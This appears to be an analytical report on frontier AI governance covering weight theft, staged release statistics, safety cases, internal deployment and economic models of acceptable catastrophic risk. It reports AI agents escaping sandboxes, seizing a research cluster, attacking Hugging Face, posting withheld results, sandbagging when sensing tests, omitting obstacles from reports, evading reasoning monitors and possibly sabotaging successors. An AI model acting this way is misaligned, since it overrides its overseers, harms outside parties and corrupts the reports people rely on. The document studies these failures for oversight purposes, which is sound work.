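Nobody can cut off a thief who has copied the model itself. The filters are separate programs, so the stolen copy runs without them. In July OpenAI's own agents took full control of one of the company's research clusters, which suggests that a skilled intruder might manage it too. A company can slow the theft by limiting how fast data leaves its computers. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, takes up about 2.4 terabytes. Copying it would take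 under seven hours at 100 megabytes per second, but about 28 days at 1 megabyte per second. The lower limit gives the company much longer to notice.

Competitors can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its parameters by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to do this. If a competitor then released the copy as an open-weight model, the defenders' head start would shrink.

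### The power of those who have access

Early access gives companies an advantage over their rivals. The first Mythos partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with security firms that had to wait. When the US government vetted GPT-5.6 customers, it gained influence over which companies would get a new tool first. Its export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Nothing suggests that officials used this power to reward friends or punish critics, but an approval process without published criteria would make such favouritism hard to detect.

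The developer always has access to its own model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 refers to safeguards on frontier AI development, meaning using the models to build other leading models. Such limits might slow recursive self-improvement at other companies, but they would also hold back competitors while Anthropic's own researchers kept using Claude.

On 22 May, Anthropic also had a list of 827 confirmed flaws in widely used software, all apparently serious, that it had not yet reported to the people who could repair them. If an employee leaked the list, a spy stole it or a government forced Anthropic to hand it over, others would learn ways into that software that its owners did not know about.

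Wider access spreads this power more evenly. Anthropic has moved from about 50 organisations to a programme open to applicants on any paid plan. It has also set aside $35 million of free use for open-source developers and others who protect critical systems, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run this kind of work, which would take some decisions away from the company. But each new user might also misuse the model or lose control of an account.

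### Trusted users, untrusted models

Vetting customers does not stop a model from misbehaving on its own. A hospital's security team might ask Mythos to test one server, and the model might find a password and use it to enter another hospital's network. An identity check would not prevent this, because the team is who it claims to be. In a real case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working for OpenAI.

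Anthropic measured this tendency in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security reports how often each model used passwords or files outside the sandbox.

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The improvement since June is large, but 3.1% is still more than 50 scenarios. Approved customers may also be the most exposed, because they run the version with the fewest filters and use it on real networks. The rate outside the laboratory could be higher. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the output of both 5.2 models than in that of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

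## Does releasing a system in stages catch dangers in time?

Staged release means widening a system's use step by step, with a check before each step. Anthropic did this with Mythos in 2026, starting with about 50 organisations. OpenAI tried a version of it in 2019 with a model that could do little more than write paragraphs.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. The model could continue a news story plausibly for several paragraphs when given its opening. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only the smallest of four versions. It wanted to see how people used each version before publishing a larger one, and to give outsiders time to study the risks.

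| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Readers' credibility rating, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

In May OpenAI shared the unpublished versions of GPT-2 with researchers working on misuse. By August it knew that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In a Cornell University study of news stories written by the three larger versions, readers rated the largest only slightly more credible than the one before it, and OpenAI took this as a reason to publish. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, but the company thought this too unreliable to use alone. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI reported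 no strong evidence of misuse, but admitted that it couldn't know of every threat.

In August 2019, before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of it, which had taken about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI also could not have reversed any of its four releases, because people had already downloaded the parameters. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so its release is weak evidence about whether releasing a system in stages would expose a serious danger. The relaxation of the DNA guidelines is similarly weak evidence.

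Starting in June 2020, OpenAI instead let customers use GPT-3 over the internet without giving them a copy. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, the company began with a private trial, capped how much each customer could generate, and tried riskier uses, such as long articles, with a few customers first. These stages revealed unexpected misuse. OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation, but it also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and with people role-playing racist fantasies. The company also admitted that it had at first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, and had filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have.

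### What a quiet stage proves

Suppose a company lets people use a new model 1,000 times and nothing goes wrong. If p is the chance of disaster on each use, the chance of n clean uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make the clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value left is the one that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n this gives

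p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean uses, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

| Clean uses | Highest rate they leave open | Failures at that rate in the next million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Releasing a system in stages can reveal common faults after only a few failures. A model that fails 0.3% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once in its first 1,000 uses, and would fail about three times on average. If a company opened the same model to a million uses at once, it would cause about 3,000 failures. If the failures are recoverable, stopping after the first few is much better than letting thousands happen.

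When a failure is irreversible, releasing a system in stages can help only if smaller incidents come first. Suppose that for every disaster there are 100 lesser incidents with the same cause, such as an agent that probes a network and gives up. A thousand uses without a lesser incident would then limit those incidents to 0.3% of uses and disasters to 0.003%. But the 100-to-1 ratio is a guess, and the incidents help only if somebody notices them and acts. OpenAI had such warnings in May 2026, weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

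A stage must also last long enough for people to notice problems. In July OpenAI's security alert came 11 days after the agents regained internet access, so a one-week stage would have ended before the alert. Releases now move quickly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got the model on 3 September, with other paying customers to follow. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged the same day that the company was still uncertain how a new model would behave after release.

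### Why the next stage may be different

The 3/n bound holds only if later uses resemble earlier ones. In a staged release they almost certainly won't, because each stage is meant to add new users and tasks.

The first users are usually the most trustworthy. If 1 person in 100,000 would use a model to cause a disaster, a trial with 1,000 people has a 99% chance of including no such people, even if the company picks them at random. A release to 10 million people would include about 100 of them.

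Customers also give a model longer tasks as they come to rely on it. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something seriously wrong in each hour of work. On a five-minute task the risk is about 1 in 12,000, so the problem probably wouldn't occur in a trial of 1,000 such tasks. On a 40-hour task the risk is about 4%.

A more capable model can turn a rare failure into a common one. If an attack needs ten steps in a row to succeed, a model that manages each step half the time completes the attack about once in 1,000 attempts. A successor that manages each step 90% of the time completes it in about 35% of attempts. Uses of the old model without incident are therefore very weak evidence that the new one is safe, and the count of such uses has to start again with each more capable model.

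The last difference is that an AI model may recognise when it is being tested. Between 2009 and 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut emissions until the test ended. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model could learn something similar in training if good behaviour earned rewards only in tests. Suppose a model passes 1,000 safety tests but recognises 900 of them as tests. Only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the task is real, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises all 1,000, the tests put no limit on its failure rate in real use.

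OpenAI reports that its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness, or recognizing that it is being tested, than GPT-6 Astra. The finding comes from the model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's high-level biology tests, but Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. thezvi's best guess is that the model sensed it was being tested and held back, though ordinary differences between the tests could also explain the gap.

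### What developers must show before each stage

OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one. The protections change as the model moves through the stages.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxes without live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, their code and messages, much of the internet | The model's own behaviour, system controls and live monitoring |
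| External deployment | Customers and their computers | The same, plus safeguards against misuse |

The model's behaviour matters more with each stage because the barriers around it get weaker. The review therefore has to establish that the model can be trusted with more access than it had while the company was gathering the evidence.

OpenAI wants to use a safety case for this. Safety cases are common in dangerous industries. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator claims that its platform is acceptably safe, divides this claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. The burden of proof is on the operator, as it is on the applicant for a reactor licence.

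A safety case can also hide a danger. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the safety case riddled with errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway".

Applying the method to AI raises further problems. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI need rethinking. Each case covers only one stated use, which complicates staged release, because an argument about a model in a sandbox doesn't cover the same model in a company's code. OpenAI accepts that it can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Its *Towards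 safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". But it holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists much of what such documents should cover:

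- Developers clean up the training tasks and penalise models that cheat on them.
- They track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits that block further work.
- Automatic graders never see the model's step-by-step reasoning.
- Agents' records go into storage that nobody can alter afterwards.
- Monitors watch for misbehaviour as it happens and can pause a run before it does harm.

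The rule about graders protects monitorability, which is how reliably overseers can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easy to catch. If graders marked the reasoning as well as the result, the model could score higher by leaving out the plan while continuing to cheat. The limit on test recognition has a similar weakness, because developers can count only the cases they detect, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

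Several senior managers, such as a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incident. Developers should also be able to trace and undo everything a faulty model has been used for, such as writing training data for another model. These rules are useful, but everyone with a veto works for the company.

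A simple calculation shows how such a case might support a move into internal use. A developer has run 300 realistic tests in which the model never tried to get round its controls, so the rate of such attempts is probably below 1%. In separate trials, monitors missed 1 in 20 attempts that researchers had staged. If the two figures carry over, the chance of an undetected attempt on any task is at most

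0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000. But a model that tries to get round its controls may also hide its reasoning. If monitors missed half of those attempts, the figure would be 1 in 200. An honest safety case would have to say which of these numbers the evidence supports, and then multiply by the number of tasks.

The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. For later stages, OpenAI uses capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards before work continues. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model at the "High" level. At "Critical", it also requires them during development, whether or not the company plans a release. An internal committee recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated Critical for cybersecurity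 and High for biology, and it is the first model OpenAI has released that is rated High for AI self-improvement.

Shortly before Fable 5 launched in June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give officials new models for testing 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Several national security agencies share the testing. Thirty days is long enough to find many faults, but a company may have been using the model internally for months by then.

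### Holding a model back

A check before each stage is useful only if a model can fail it, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. The model could finish difficult tasks with less human help than earlier models, and OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was less honest with users about its actions. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI told the press that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

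Saachi Jain, who runs OpenAI's safety systems, described the problem as a trade-off. A model that never exceeds its permissions may also give up as soon as a task becomes difficult, and customers pay for models that keep going, as the July agents did.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. The company says it widened its monitoring for unauthorised actions, strengthened containment during training and testing, and adjusted what the model refuses after finding that it had become easier to jailbreak. It says it also limited the version with the fewest cybersecurity refusals to a smaller group of approved users.

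It is harder to tell what changed in the model itself, because OpenAI's system card compares 6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, not 6.1. On most alignment tests, 6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. Since 6.1 had done worse than its predecessor, 6.2 has probably reversed that decline, if the tests are comparable. But OpenAI also reports that 6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work, which is similar to one of the faults that led the company to hold 6.1 back. In some tests, 6.2 was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi concludes that OpenAI is losing ground, because we should expect models to get better at misleading tests, and similar scores then mean less.

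OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced a 20% cut in the price of using Astra, and the company says the model beats GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Customers usually give a model more tasks when it becomes cheaper to use, and if it is no safer per task, it will then cause more failures.

Anthropic has gone further. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures caught up, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. The same report quotes him calling the delays costly. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, his reason is that safeguards against misuse are not yet strong enough. Anthropic had put Fable 5.2 on general sale three weeks earlier, so the pause affects later models. Amodei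 has separately delayed training the next model.

The two companies held models back for different reasons, so they need different evidence. OpenAI was worried about how 6.1 behaved, and more supervised use by its own staff could show whether a successor behaves better. Anthropic is worried about what strangers would do with its models, which no amount of use by honest employees can test. Anthropic has to invite outsiders to attack its filters, and then estimate how much more determined a real attacker would be.

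### The internal stage

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened before release, although companies have treated internal use as the safe stage. In July, a day before it announced the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn another unreleased model from internal use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the company had told this model to keep some test results private, but the model broke through its restrictions to reach the internet and posted them publicly. The same model had made headlines in May for disproving a conjecture of Erdős in geometry.

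OpenAI revisited this model's controls and built new ones, which set back its research somewhat. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praises OpenAI for this and for publishing a candid account, but doubts the approach. Repairing a model step by step can work if the developer uses each incident to find the underlying cause. If the developer only blocks the latest trick, the model still tends to get round restrictions and becomes better at it, so the visible incidents stop while the danger remains.

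An internal model can do more harm than a public one in several ways. Staff often test versions with the safety training removed, and a dishonest employee could use one for a cyberattack. The model also works on the company's own code, including the code for its successors. Transformer describes how a model could alter a few results, hide others or steer researchers towards dead ends. OpenAI identifies the same danger in the GPT-6.2 system card and notes that such work could look ordinary and cause no immediate harm. Finding no problems during the internal stage is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't sabotaged anything. If it has corrupted the tests, they may also miss problems in its successor.

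Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face attack to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't aboard. Aircraft makers need official permission for test flights, and fly them away from towns. The rules for internal AI use are much looser. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed developers, one said it had finished outside safety tests before using a model widely inside the company, and another said it had finished them afterwards. A third had finished only the tests for hacking, scheming and the model's awareness of its situation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, and internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. Amodei now wants the law to require risk assessments for internal models too.

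The outside assessors at OpenAI are looking mainly at training and internal use. thezvi reports that Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that hard testing doesn't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Checking the third would be especially useful because it concerns what models did on real work. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, saying that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, though they may ask for others. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently, but they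 may report a refusal to confirm.

The hardest question is what to do with a model that never passes. Axios reported on 24 November that staff also doubted whether the public should ever get some of the unreleased models. According to Daily Sabah, more than two dozen people described a debate over whether companies should keep future models for internal use only or stop training new ones. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted training to halt. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

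Anthropic is right about this. Keeping a model inside the company prevents misuse by the public, but it leaves the danger of losing control, since the model can still reach the company's code, computers and staff. It also gives the company an advantage over everyone else. The company can share some of the benefit without releasing the model, as happened when mathematicians checked the Riemann proof, but only where outsiders can verify the work. A company that thought a model too dangerous to sell would need a separate argument for continuing to use it, and the evidence against selling it would usually count against using it too.

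The Axios account contains no measurements, so outsiders cannot tell whether employees have seen a rise in dangerous behaviour or are reacting to a few alarming examples. It would help to know how many unauthorised actions each model attempts per 1,000 hours of internal work and what share of them the monitors catch. After its four months at OpenAI, Apollo plans to publish a report on internal deployment and on whether monitors can detect subversion.

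## How much risk would the benefits justify?

When Anthropic and OpenAI held models back in 2026, neither said what probability of disaster it would have accepted. Several economists and philosophers have tried to work out what that probability should depend on.

### The break-even rule

Let V₀ be the value of the future without superintelligence and V₁ its value if people build one and all goes well. Count a disaster as worth zero. If the chance of disaster is p, building the system is worth (1 − p) × V₁ on average, which is more than V₀ only when

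p < 1 − V₀/V₁

Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average and a successful superintelligence would add 20. The highest acceptable chance of disaster is 1 − 40/60, or one in three. At that risk, a two-in-three chance of living 60 more years gives an average of 40, the same as without superintelligence.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gets a much higher limit from a more optimistic assumption. He assumes superintelligent medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The limit is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. He counts only the interests of people alive now.

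That choice matters a great deal. The next table goes back to the modest gain of 20 years and changes only whose years count.

| Whose remaining years count | V₀ | V₁ | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with 10 years left | 10 years | 30 years | 67% |
| A person with 60 years left | 60 years | 80 years | 25% |
| All 8 billion people now alive | 320 billion years | 480 billion years | 33% |
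| The same 8 billion and 800 billion people born later | 64.3 trillion years | 64.5 trillion years | 0.25% |

The last row is based on the assumption that later people would live for 80 years with or without superintelligence, so success would not benefit them, but they would lose all 80 years in a disaster. If success also gave them 20 extra years, the limit would be about 20%. Anyone who uses the rule therefore has to decide how much future people count and how much of the benefit would reach them.

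### Growth against extinction

People also hope that AI will make them richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk extra wealth could justify. In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. People should keep using it as long as

δ × v ≤ g

Here δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of ordinary consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States, where people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000 a year. With a yearly risk of 1% and growth of 10%, δ × v starts at 6%, which is less than g, so using the AI is worth the risk. As consumption grows, people have more to lose by dying, so v rises, and they should stop using the AI when v reaches 10.

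How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. People should use the AI for 40 years, by which time they consume 55 times as much and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster, and they should stop after 4.5 years, when they consume 57% more and have run a 4% risk.

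The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, then 2% × 6 is 12%, and even if γ is 1, the advice changes from using the AI for 40 years to not using it at all. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up".

In his second model, people take the whole risk at once, so he doesn't need the yearly figure, and the break-even rule gives the limit. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average.

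| γ | AI brings 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the last column, infinite wealth hardly raises the limit once γ is 2 or more, because wellbeing then has a ceiling. In Jones's figures, with γ at 2, a typical American's yearly wellbeing is 6 units and the ceiling is 7. The break-even rule would give a limit of 1 − 6/7, or 14%, but ordinary growth would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, which halves the limit to 7.1%.

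That ceiling does not apply to longer life. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years and raises the highest acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%, because people would be risking years of life to gain years of life. On this account, the case for taking a large risk depends far more on medicine than on wealth.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the limit. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the limit from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because Jones adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, and longer lives mean a larger population. The 91% therefore depends on the view that a larger population is better in itself.

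Jones and Bostrom also treat a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people see extinction as worse, which would lower the limits.

### Gradual adoption

In Jones's second model, people must accept or refuse the whole gamble. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), they can adopt a new technology in one part of the economy at a time. The technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. The harm need not be extinction, but some of it is irreversible. For example, schools that rely on language models may be unable to give them up even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

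Their main example uses these assumptions:

- There is a 20% chance that the technology is the harmful kind. A survey of AI experts gave a median of about 10% for existential risk, and Acemoglu and Lensman doubled it to allow for lesser disasters.
- If the technology is harmful, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average.
- Half of the sectors that are using it by then cannot switch back.
- In each of those sectors, the damage is one to five times the value of what the sector produces.

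Every quiet year is good news. If the technology is harmful, the chance that 20 years pass without a disaster is about 37%, and if it is harmless the chance is 100%. After 20 quiet years, the probability that it is harmful has therefore fallen from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.37) / (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8) ≈ 8%

The best plan is to begin with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and add others as confidence grows. If the old technology improves at 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new one improves at 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it improves at 3.8%.

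In the model, a more promising technology should spread more slowly, partly because a disaster does more damage when the technology is more capable. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses a smaller share of it. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement instead justifies earlier adoption.

Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it may cause. A government could tax each sector's use to cover the rest of the damage, but it would need to know a great deal about every sector. It could instead let low-risk sectors decide when to adopt and bar the most dangerous ones until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman show that, under their assumptions, some rule of this kind is always better than none.

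The model's weakest assumption is that society learns as much from a year without a disaster when a system has ten users as when it has ten million. That is reasonable for faults that show up early, but not for harms that appear only when a system is widespread or much more capable. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might raise the risk, or teach people more than waiting would, but leave both possibilities to later work.

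### When to stop waiting

In these models people cannot make the technology safer by working on it. Once they can, they have to decide how long to wait. Let S be the chance that a launch goes well and V the value of a success. Waiting raises S as researchers solve problems, and lowers V as people die before they can benefit. It is worth waiting as long as the proportional gain in the chance of survival exceeds the proportional loss of value from delay:

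S′/S > −V′/V

S′ and V′ are the yearly rates at which S and V change.

The people in Bostrom's model have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5% of them die each year. Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| Years waited | Risk at launch | Proportional gain in survival from another year | Loss from another year |
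|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 30% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 19% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

Under the rule, the best time to launch is after about nine years, or 9.4 according to a table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The risk at launch would still be 19%, but another year of work would on average save fewer lives than would be lost by waiting. If safety work halved the risk every year, the wait would shrink to 3.9 years and the risk at launch to about 3%. If the risk were only 1% to begin with, and safety work again removed a tenth of it each year, the best choice under the rule would be to launch immediately.

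If we count future generations, the main loss from delay is the chance that some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, ends humanity first, since people born later could still enjoy a later success. Bostrom describes an earlier model by Binder (2021) that works this way. If other catastrophes had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of ending humanity, the best wait in the example above would be about 38 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be below 1%.

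Bostrom left this view for later work. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would cite its calculation as if it supported acceleration, even though it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse counting only existing people as the correct view overall, but thinks it may be part of a better one.

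Small mistakes can also change the advice. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended Jones's model so that people could pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in the program that calculated the best pause. The program had found an answer that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the error corrected, the best choice is sometimes to pause.

### If safety work stalls

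Suppose that safety work in the example stops reducing the risk after three years, when the risk at launch is 36%. Waiting another year would then lose 2.5% of the value without making the launch any safer. If nobody expects progress to resume, there is no reason to wait, and the choice is between launching immediately and never launching.

Under the break-even rule, people who expect to live for 1,400 years after a success should launch, because a 36% risk is far below their limit of 97%. People who expect only 20 extra years should never launch, because their limit is 33%. Bostrom's results show the same split. In his basic model with no safety progress, the best choice is to launch immediately at any risk up to 95%, and never to launch at 99%. The limit falls if people care less about distant years. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, it drops from 97% to about 44%.

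Waiting through a stall can be worthwhile if the stall might end. Suppose that five more years could bring a discovery that halves the risk from 36% to 18%. The chance of survival would rise from 64% to 82%, a proportional gain of 29%, while deaths over those five years would cause a loss of about 12%. Waiting would be worthwhile if the discovery had at least a 46% chance. A planner who looked only one year ahead would see no gain from waiting and would launch too soon.

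A pause is therefore worth much more if somebody has decided beforehand how to use it and how to tell whether the work is succeeding. This is also a reason to measure progress in safety as carefully as companies measure progress in capability.

### Proceeding with safeguards

Amodei wants to keep building AI, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he argues that stopping would deprive people of such cures or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. In terms of the waiting rule, he thinks a year's delay would have added almost no safety then but would add a great deal now.

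This position lacks a rule for when to stop. Amodei's aim of a "very small" risk gives a company no limit to test against, and he has not said what he would do if safety work stalled. The company that gains most from going ahead also judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Acemoglu and Lensman's model suggests that such a company would move too fast even if it estimated the danger correctly, because other people would bear much of the damage. Outside evaluators could correct its estimates, but it would still have an incentive to move too fast.

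### Developing, then pausing before full use

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause before putting it to full use. He expects safety work to go slowly until that system exists, because researchers can only study weaker ones. After that, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns. In his models, the best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years.

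He would also base the length of the wait before launch on test results. In one version, each test fails with a probability equal to the true risk, so a system with a 95% chance of causing a disaster fails nearly every time. Developers launch soon after a run of passes and keep working after failures. He says such tests would catch a terrible system but usually could not distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

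His models assume that the danger from the new system comes at launch, but a finished system could do harm during the pause, as other AI models did in 2026 during training and testing. Suppose that keeping the system carried a 10% chance of disaster each year. The expected loss from waiting would then be about 12.5% a year, including ordinary deaths. The first year of safety work in the example above gains only 10%, so even that year would not be worth the wait. The rule would favor launching immediately despite a 50% risk, which is an argument against having built the system. Moving quickly to a finished system is sensible only if containment is good enough to make the pause safe.

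Bostrom himself lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later ones, push the work into military programmes, or last so long that it became a permanent ban. A pause also requires a developer with time to spare, and he thinks the leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for speed and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But a reader who accepted its numbers would find much more support in it for hurrying than for stopping.

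### Building no superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most uncompromising case against building superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train AI systems without understanding how they work inside, so nobody can choose what goals a system ends up with. They compare this to evolution. People evolved a taste for sugar because it supplies energy, but later invented sweeteners that supply none. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence whose goals had drifted in a similar way would have uses for the Earth's resources and no reason to leave any for humans. Nobody would survive, so its makers could not learn from the mistake.

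Bostrom reports that they want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date, though they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

If they are right that disaster is almost certain, the risk of launching now exceeds every limit worked out above, including Bostrom's 97%. But a later launch might still be justified under the waiting rule. With a starting risk of 99% and safety work that removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best wait in Bostrom's basic model is 16 years. If safety work removes only 0.1% a year, the wait is 58 years. So the dispute is as much about how fast safety work can reduce the risk as about how large the risk is today, and nobody has measured that speed for a system that does not exist.

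The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Supporters need not believe that disaster is almost certain, since the ban puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a reactor licence does. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon among the supporters.

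Delaying superintelligence could also lead to deaths. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Superintelligence could not save all of them, but if it could save even a tenth, a ten-year ban would lead to 62 million preventable deaths. The conditions for lifting the ban may also be impossible to meet. The Statement has no criteria for showing that a superintelligence is safe, and researchers cannot test one while building it is banned. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a powerful and oppressive authority.

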